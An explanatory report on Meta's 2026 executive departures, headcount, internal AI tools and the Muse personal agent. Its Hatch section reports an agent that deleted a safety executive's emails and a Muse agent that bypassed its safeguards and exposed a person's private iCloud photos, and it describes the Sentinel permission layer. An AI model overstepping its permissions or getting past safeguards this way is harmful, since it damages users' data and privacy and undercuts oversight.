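Dalton Smith's reasons for leaving Meta are not public. Reuters reported none in June, and The Next Web noted that Meta had not said why she was leaving or where she was going. Nothing more seems to have come out by early December from her, her colleagues or a new employer. Press.pl's *Rohit Patel przestał być dyrektorem Meta AI. Od Zuckerberga odchodzą kolejne osoby* (28 October) counts her departure among the most important recent exits from Meta but gives no reason for it and mentions no new job.

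In her announcement, she said she would help move her team to "what's next", so she expected something about the team to change. Perhaps Bosworth had already decided to change its work, and she didn't want the job that remained. Or perhaps she resigned first, and Bosworth then had to decide what to do with the team. An early June memo about the team's future would suggest that Bosworth's decision came before hers, but nobody has published one.

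### What might have driven her out?

Four weeks before her announcement, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second wave of layoffs. This may have made her job less important, since Meta no longer needed agents to cover for as many lost employees. Four weeks is also a plausible time for an executive to notice this and decide to leave. But Zuckerberg did not cancel work on AI tools such as Metamate. This explanation would be much stronger if a budget or plan showed that Meta shrank her unit after 19 May.

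The loss of Manus matches the timing of her departure even better, because Meta cut off employees' access to the tool about two weeks before she announced she was leaving. But she was still promising staff features from Manus after China's order, and those features were only one part of the new Metamate. This explanation would be stronger if messages showed that the rest of the release depended on Manus, or that she had objected to how Meta handled the separation.

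Employees' hostility is harder to assess. No published account makes Dalton Smith responsible for the things employees criticised in the complaints reporters quoted, but she may still have found Meta an unpleasant place to work. *Inside Meta, layoffs and AI shakeups have pushed morale to the edge* (Barth, 2026) cites a Business Insider report that Bosworth compared morale in June to morale after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained Facebook users' data. Dalton Smith was at the company when that scandal broke in 2018 and stayed for another eight years, so low morale alone was not enough to make her leave then. Only she or a close colleague could say whether it was in 2026.

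The new Metamate features were due on 1 June, 16 days before her announcement. She might have resigned over a missed target or lost Bosworth's confidence because of it, or she might have left because her team had met the target and she had delivered what she promised. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that Tulloch had delayed leaving until the company launched its new AI models and its assistant, Muse. A dated list of what Metamate could do in early June would help to show whether her team met the target. Her offer to stay and work with Bosworth counts slightly against a dismissal, though companies sometimes arrange polite exits for people they have pushed out.

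She may also have wanted to do something else after eleven years. The main objection is that she took on a new role in April, which someone with firm plans to leave in June would probably have avoided. But an outside offer can arrive at any time, and two months is long enough to realise that a new job is not what you wanted. Evidence that she was discussing another job before April would rule out most of the explanations based on events in May and June.

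### Why the timing proves little

Meta announced the recording software on 21 April. China's Manus order followed on 27 April, the protest flyers on 12 May, the layoffs on 20 May, the Manus cut-off at the start of June and Bosworth's memo on 15 June. Every day from 21 April to 17 June was within two weeks of at least one of these events. Her departure would have looked significant on any of those days, so its timing is very weak evidence that one of these events caused it.

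People also leave large companies all the time. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that analyses career data, reports turnover of about 9% for engineers and 13% for sales and design staff across 12 large technology companies, including Meta. These are presumably annual rates. It gives no figure for product executives. At a rate of 10%, a company with 78,000 employees loses about 150 people a week, and some of them will be senior.

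The turmoil probably made people at Meta more likely to leave. If it doubled the rate from 10% to 20% a year, half of those who left would have gone anyway, and an outsider who blamed the turmoil for any particular exit would be right about half the time. If it tripled the rate, the outsider would still be wrong about a third of the time. So even good evidence about morale across the company can't establish one person's reasons for leaving. She may also have had several reasons, none of them sufficient alone.

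### Who else left Meta in 2026?

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had a publicly known reason for leaving. He had led the company's AI research since 2013 and left in January because he disagreed with its strategy, according to National Technology News. Meta was spending heavily on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but LeCun told the Financial Times that month that they were a "dead end when it comes to superintelligence".

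Rohit Patel, a director in Meta's Superintelligence Labs, left after eight years to start a company, Ndoc. Press.pl reports that Ndoc is building an AI-based replacement for programs such as Word and Excel. Tulloch's reasons were unclear even to Semafor, which broke the news. Press.pl also lists the policy chief, Joel Kaplan, among those who have left, but according to Law360's *Meta Policy Chief To Leave After 15 Years*, Kaplan isn't leaving until 2027.

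The closest comparison with Dalton Smith is Ha Thai, whose exit became public a day after hers. Axios' *Ha Thai departs Meta to lead comms for OpenAI devices* (2026) reports that Thai had worked at Meta for nearly ten years, most recently running communications for Reality Labs and supporting Bosworth.

| Who | Job at Meta | When the exit happened or became public | Reported reason or next job |
|---|---|---|---|
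| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist | January | Disagreement over strategy |
| Emily Dalton Smith | Product head for internal AI tools | 17 June | None |
| Ha Thai | Communications head, Reality Labs | 18 June | Job at OpenAI |
| Andrew Tulloch | AI researcher | 9 September | Unclear |
| Rohit Patel | Director, Superintelligence Labs | October | Founded Ndoc |

Researchers such as LeCun and Tulloch are in a different job market from someone who manages an internal programme. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes a small group of researchers who can choose between rival labs. They move for money, computing power, influence over what a lab builds and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Some want to use their bargaining power before AI automates more of their work. Meta spent heavily to recruit such researchers for Alexandr Wang's operation, and several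 left quickly, some for OpenAI.

The bidding war for researchers is a poor explanation for Dalton Smith's exit. A researcher who can train models at one lab can do so at another, but her last job depended more on knowing Meta's own tools and the people who used them, and that knowledge is less useful to a competitor. The wider market for product managers was also weak, though a vice president with her experience was not a typical candidate. SignalFire found that the 12 large companies were hiring 39% fewer product managers than in 2019, compared with 11% fewer engineers.

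Thai's move shows that AI labs recruit managers as well. She had spent nearly two decades in communications for consumer hardware, and OpenAI offered her a vice president's job in the same field. An offer like that is enough to explain an exit even without the reorganisation, so the two departures need not share a cause, although both women worked with Bosworth. Dalton Smith may also have had an offer, but none is publicly known.

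### Was there a resignation wave?

The claim that Meta suffered a "resignation wave" comes mainly from Gergely, who wrote in August that the layoffs and compulsory transfers had driven away engineers Meta wanted to keep. The best evidence for it is a change in how Meta treated people who resigned. Long-serving engineers said the company had previously let people leave without a counter-offer. It now offered many senior engineers from $400,000 to more than $1 million in shares over three years if they stayed. A company is unlikely to start doing this unless it is worried about whom it is losing.

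Meta's offers to keep engineers often failed. Gergely confirmed three cases in which Meta offered more than $1 million in shares to an engineer Anthropic was trying to hire. Two refused and went to Anthropic, and the third accepted but left for Anthropic a month later, giving up the shares. Another engineer, whom Meta had moved into AI data labelling, was ready to take a pay cut to join Google, and used Meta's counter-offer to get more money from Google.

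These accounts are detailed and consistent, but they come from a small number of people. Gergely spoke to seven engineers who had received counter-offers, and people who get counter-offers have mostly tried to leave. He gives no turnover rate, so his reporting can't show how many more engineers were leaving than in a normal year. He also writes that Meta was losing product managers, but his examples are all engineers.

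Figures from before 2026 show that Meta was hiring more technical staff than it lost. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reports SignalFire's finding that two engineers had joined Meta in the previous year for each one who left. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites the data company Zeki's finding that Meta hired three researchers and advanced engineers in 2025 for each one it lost. Zeki leaves out managers and executives, so its data would not cover Dalton Smith.

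Early exits were common at Meta. Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) reports SignalFire's finding that 64% of Meta's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic. Meta's figure is equivalent to losing 20% of new recruits a year, although its layoffs in 2022 and 2023 may account for some of the loss.

No comparable ratio of hires to departures is available for Meta in 2026. Such a ratio can fall because a company hires fewer people, even if no more leave. For example, if departures stay at 100 while hires drop from 300 to 100, the ratio falls from 3:1 to 1:1. Meta decided in April not to fill 6,000 openings, so its ratio would probably have fallen even if departures had not risen.

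Meta's total headcount has the same problem. The company had 78,450 employees at the end of September 2025 (Meta, 2025) and 66,775 a year later (Veiga, 2026), a drop of 15%. The December figure in the table comes from Meta's full-year results (Meta, 2026), and the others come from later quarterly results.

| Date | Employees | Change over the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 78,450 | |
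| 31 December 2025 | 78,865 | +415 |
| 31 March 2026 | 77,986 | −879 |
| 30 June 2026 | 75,472 | −2,514 |
| 30 September 2026 | 66,775 | −8,697 |

Meta's headcount fell by 2,514 between April and June, but this may not reflect an unusual number of resignations. The roughly 8,000 people laid off in May don't explain the fall, because Meta was still counting them. At 10% turnover, however, about 1,950 people would leave in any quarter, and Quartz (2026) reports that Meta also cut about 700 jobs in March. If those 700 people left the headcount after the end of March, the cuts, ordinary turnover and a complete stop to hiring would together explain the whole fall. Meta did not stop hiring completely, so more than 2,514 people must have left, but outsiders can't tell how many more without knowing how many it hired.

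The third-quarter headcount doesn't show clearly whether there was a wave of resignations either. Meta had said only that most of the 8,000 people would be gone by the end of September. If all of them were out of the headcount by then, the rest of the workforce shrank by only about 700, which doesn't look like a wave, but if only 6,000 were, it shrank by about 2,700. A quarterly count of voluntary resignations would settle the question, but Meta has not published one.

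Many resignations may also come later. Meta's shares cost about $200 in March 2022 and March 2023 and about $540 when Gergely wrote. An employee who received $200,000 in shares at the lower price got 1,000 of them, worth $540,000 in August 2026. A new $200,000 award would be only 370 shares. Gergely expects total pay to fall for many such employees at the end of 2026 unless Meta makes unusually large awards, and some engineers told him they were waiting to see their awards around January. If many of them then leave, lower pay could be as much a cause as the reorganisation.

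## What became of the work after June 2026?

No available source names a successor to Dalton Smith or shows whether Metamate gained the features she had promised. Meta kept building AI tools for its staff. By early September it had asked engineers to help train an in-house coding agent, let employees try a new agent called Hatch, and begun moving its internal chat to Slack because agents work better there. It had also stopped grading employees on how much AI they used.

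Particle.news's *Meta Product Lead for Internal AI Resigns After Two Months* reported in June that her post was vacant and that Meta had not publicly named a successor. Meta may have filled the post since then without announcing it, since her own appointment is publicly known only from internal memos. It may also have split up the team.

On 17 June, in the last official statement about Metamate, a spokesperson said Meta was still adding AI tools to it. It is unclear whether the file search, coding from chats, memory or dashboards were ever added, or whether employees still use a program called Metamate. Later reports do not mention the name, but this proves little because Meta sometimes renames its tools. Its coding assistant DevMate, for example, became MetaCode, according to BestHub, a site for software developers.

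### MetaCode and the move to Slack

The Information, a technology news site, reports that Maher Saba asked engineers across Meta to use the MetaCode agent for at least one code change they submit for review each week. When the agent gets something wrong, they are supposed to fix it and submit the correction. The request probably dates from the summer of 2026.

Suppose an engineer asks MetaCode to stop an app from crashing when a photo is missing. The agent adds a check in one place but misses a second, so the engineer adds the check there. Meta now has the task, the failed attempt and a working answer from someone who knows the code, which together are more useful for training than the finished code alone. If 5,000 engineers each gave MetaCode one task a week, Meta would collect more than 20,000 examples a month, though many would contain no mistake.

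Saba said this feedback had already made Meta's latest model, Muse Spark 1.1, better at coding, and that the corrections would help train another model, code-named Watermelon. Saba runs the unit responsible for such data, so an independent comparison would be better evidence of the coding improvement.

The arrangement resembles the "closed loop" that Bosworth described in April, in which agents learn from employees' corrections. It also avoids one of the main objections to Meta's recording software, because engineers know which corrections they are handing over. It is unclear from the available sources whether MetaCode was formally part of the Agent Transformation Accelerator, but Saba's unit reported to Bosworth.

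Alexandr Wang told staff in a memo around the start of September that Meta was leaving Google Chat for Slack, a messaging program owned by Salesforce. The Next Web's *Meta is dropping Google Chat for Slack* reports that he cited Slack's conversational interface, developer tools and integrations, which are ready-made connections to other programs. If an employee asked in a group conversation why a test had failed, an agent could use those connections to look up the test in one program, open a repair task in another and post the answer for the whole team to see.

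Meta wanted a place where many different agents could work. It already had an AI model in its chat, since Google Chat had Google's Gemini built in, as Gazetteer SF had reported. Wang conceded that "not all of us are building agents today", as Pearl quoted him, but expected everyone to benefit from having more of them. Dalton Smith had wanted employees to start from a single assistant. The two ideas are compatible, since Metamate could be one of the agents in Slack, but it is unclear whether Meta connected them.

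### What is Hatch?

Employees had been able to use Hatch for several weeks by 3 September, according to a Wired report cited by Pearl. Meta encouraged but did not require them to try it. Hatch is modelled on OpenClaw, the open-source agent software that deleted a Meta safety executive's emails in February.

Hatch began as a consumer product. Mann, also writing for The Information, reported that Meta was training it on simulated copies of websites such as DoorDash, Etsy and Outlook, where an agent's mistaken orders cost no one money. Meta planned to start internal testing by the end of June. SiliconANGLE credits the product to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's dedicated AI unit, whereas Dalton Smith's team under Bosworth had been responsible for Metamate.

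On 8 September Meta released Hatch, the agent its employees had tried, to the American public as Muse, a name it also uses for its AI models. Paul reported for Reuters that the Muse agent was "known internally as Hatch".

| | Metamate | Hatch, released as Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Meta's employees | The public, with employees as testers |
| Main sources of information | Company documents and data | A person's own email, calendar, payments and other apps |
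| Typical tasks | Analysing data, scheduling meetings, summarising documents | Sending emails, shopping, booking travel |

National Technology News listed Metamate's tasks as they were before Dalton Smith's planned additions, which would have made the two products more alike.

Each Muse agent has its own browser and runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud, so it can keep working after the user closes the app. A separate system called Sentinel controls what the agent may do, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). If Muse proposes to send an email, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Users can let Muse read their calendar without letting it change anything, or approve a single purchase. Meta chose not to ask about every small step because people who get too many requests start approving them without thinking.

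Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes the agent as "secure" and "private". Employees who tested it had mixed results, according to internal posts that Paul saw. One found it so useful in arranging a three-week honeymoon that it became "the third participant". Another reported that an agent asked to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party had bypassed its safeguards and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. A third had asked it to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes. These posts don't show how often such failures happened. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, said the company had delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure and that it now met "the minimum bar".

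Muse can also phone businesses, for example to book a haircut, but some hung up when they heard an AI. In mid-September Meta switched on a feature for half its employees in which human contractors placed some of the calls. *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse* (Paul, 2026) reports that some tests suggested human callers could raise the success rate to 95–98%. Employees objected that contractors might hear private information, and one found a racist reference in a call transcript. A vice president admitted that Meta should have disclosed the arrangement properly and said the company had withdrawn the feature for now, but a spokesperson called employees' response "overwhelmingly positive".

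The phone calls show that counting completed errands can overstate what an agent does. If Meta had counted only those, it would have credited Muse with work that people did.

None of the available reports connects Muse to Metamate or to Dalton Smith's team. If Meta was already delaying the release in April, the product must have been well advanced when she started the job, so it is unlikely to have come from her work.

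### Is Meta selling its internal tools?

On 28 September, Meta launched the Meta Enterprise Platform, a business to sell AI to other companies. It will offer them Muse and Meta's AI tools, according to Dina (2026) in *“Next major pillar”: Zuckerberg launches Meta Enterprise Platform*. Chirantan "CJ" Desai left as chief executive of the database company MongoDB to run the platform. Whiting (2026) reported in *MongoDB CEO Desai Leaves For New Position At Meta* that he would answer directly to Zuckerberg. MongoDB's shares fell by as much as 27%.

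Slashdot's *Meta Taps MongoDB CEO Desai to Drive Enterprise AI Push* (2026) describes the aim as turning Meta's "models, agents and tools" into products companies can deploy themselves. "Tools" could include software Meta first built for its own staff. But no available account names Metamate or MetaCode as one of the products, or mentions Dalton Smith's former team.

An older report hints at a connection. In an article that appears to date from 2024, The Mainstream cited Prashant Ratanchandani, a Meta vice president of engineering, as saying that Metamate was not meant for general use but was helping the company explore how businesses might use AI. However, PYMNTS's *Meta Is Coming for Enterprise AI*, written in spring 2026, treated the Agent Transformation Accelerator as separate from Enterprise Solutions, an earlier Meta unit for business customers.

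Experience with Metamate would be useful to Desai, because any company that buys an office agent will want it to search files without showing them to the wrong people, and Meta had to work out how to do this for its own staff. It is unknown whether Desai's team is using that experience.

### From "tokenmaxxing" back to results

While Meta was building these tools, it was also changing how hard it pushed employees to use them. In late 2025 Janelle Gale, the chief people officer, told staff that "AI-driven impact" would become a core expectation in 2026. Particle.news' *Meta Will Make AI-Driven Impact a Core Performance Metric in 2026* reports that Meta would assess how effectively people used AI to get results or to build tools that made others more productive. It would leave individual usage figures out of the 2025 reviews. The policy was fully in force by February, according to Abdullahi's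 *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026).

Gale's policy was about results, but other targets were about quantity. One called for 65% of engineers on Meta's main apps to write at least 75% of their code with AI. If all engineers wrote equal amounts, Meta could meet that target with AI assisting just under half of all code (65% of 75% is 49%). For an individual engineer, though, the target was a specific number to reach, and Particle.news reports that guidance also tied reviews to AI-driven impact.

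Employees began competing on an even simpler measure, the number of tokens they used. A token is a fragment of text, about four characters long in English, and AI companies usually charge by how many a model reads and writes. In April, Munis (2026) described "Claudeonomics", a leaderboard that a Meta employee had built independently, which ranked the top 250 users and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". Meta said the employee chose to take it down, but a separate official dashboard remained. People called using as much AI as possible "tokenmaxxing". Gergely reports that engineers at Meta and other large companies deliberately wasted tokens to raise their scores.

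Heavy AI use is a rough sign of useful work when nobody is counting it, because people mostly turn to AI when it helps. Once the count might affect their reviews, they have another reason to use it. If two engineers fix the same bug, one might give an agent the relevant file and get a fix using 50,000 tokens, while the other has five agents read the whole project, keeps one answer and uses two million. Meta gets one fixed bug either way, but the second engineer's score is 40 times as high, and so is the bill if the price per token is the same.

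In *Meta really wants to incentivize AI usage*, Morhous gives this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. The target for AI-written code has the same weakness, since an engineer can meet it by asking an agent to make one-word changes that would be quicker by hand.

Meta may have accepted some waste. Gergely reports one engineer's view that the real aim was to raise usage. A crude target can get reluctant people to try a new tool, and some of them will find it useful. The case for such a target weakens once most people have tried the tool.

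By June the cost had become a problem. The State of AI, a newsletter, reported that Meta was capping employees' use, and Pearl cites a Financial Times report that Google had limited how many tokens Meta could buy. BestHub says Meta built a dashboard to enforce budgets and urged engineers to replace outside tools such as Claude with MetaCode. It quotes a memo predicting that internal AI spending would reach "tens of billions of dollars" on its current path. Even $10 billion would be about $130,000 per employee, so that figure needs better support. Microsoft also set budget limits for its engineers, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*.

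A central claim in the July lawsuit over the May layoffs is that counting tokens put employees on sick or parental leave at a disadvantage, because they couldn't use AI while they were away (Shopifreaks, *Meta stops grading employees on how much AI they use*, 2026). Meta disputes this.

In early September, Meta dropped AI usage from its performance review guidance. Pearl reports that under the new text, results "can be supported by AI or other means". 0dev's *Meta Removes AI Token Consumption Metrics from Developer Performance Reviews* reports that Saba and another executive, Santosh Janardhan, told engineers that reviews would depend on code quality and business results instead of token counts or AI adoption dashboards. This is fairly close to what Gale had originally announced.

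Some employees told Wired they were relieved. Meta was promoting Hatch at the same time, and Hatch uses more tokens than ordinary chatbots and coding tools. Pearl sees this as a mixed message, but Meta can reasonably offer people an expensive tool and then judge them on what they produce with it. The change should make Hatch easier to evaluate, since employees now have less reason to use it for show. Some employees were also wary of Hatch because they remembered the recording of their keystrokes or feared that layoffs would follow if it worked well.

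### Did the managers come back?

Meta also wanted more managers for its AI work by September, according to Hale's (2026) *Meta is begging some employees to step up and become managers again*. "Begging" is probably too strong, since according to another account, Meta merely asked some engineers in one AI division.

The search is consistent with Bosworth's promise in June to limit managers to about 20 direct reports. A manager who meets each person for half an hour a week spends ten hours on meetings with 20 people, compared with 25 hours for 50. Meta had expected AI-generated reports and pod leads without formal authority to make up for fewer managers. If it was recruiting managers again a few months later, those substitutes probably weren't good enough, at least in that division.

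Meta may not have returned to its old structure. A manager with 20 reports still has as many people as the largest of Meta's old product teams, and could oversee four or five pods. Meta hasn't published the number of managers before and after the change, which would show how much of the flat structure survived.

It is also unclear whether Meta made further cuts or reorganised again between October and early December. Zuckerberg's statement in May covered only company-wide layoffs, and the latest available headcount is from the end of September. Meta's full-year results should include a figure for December.
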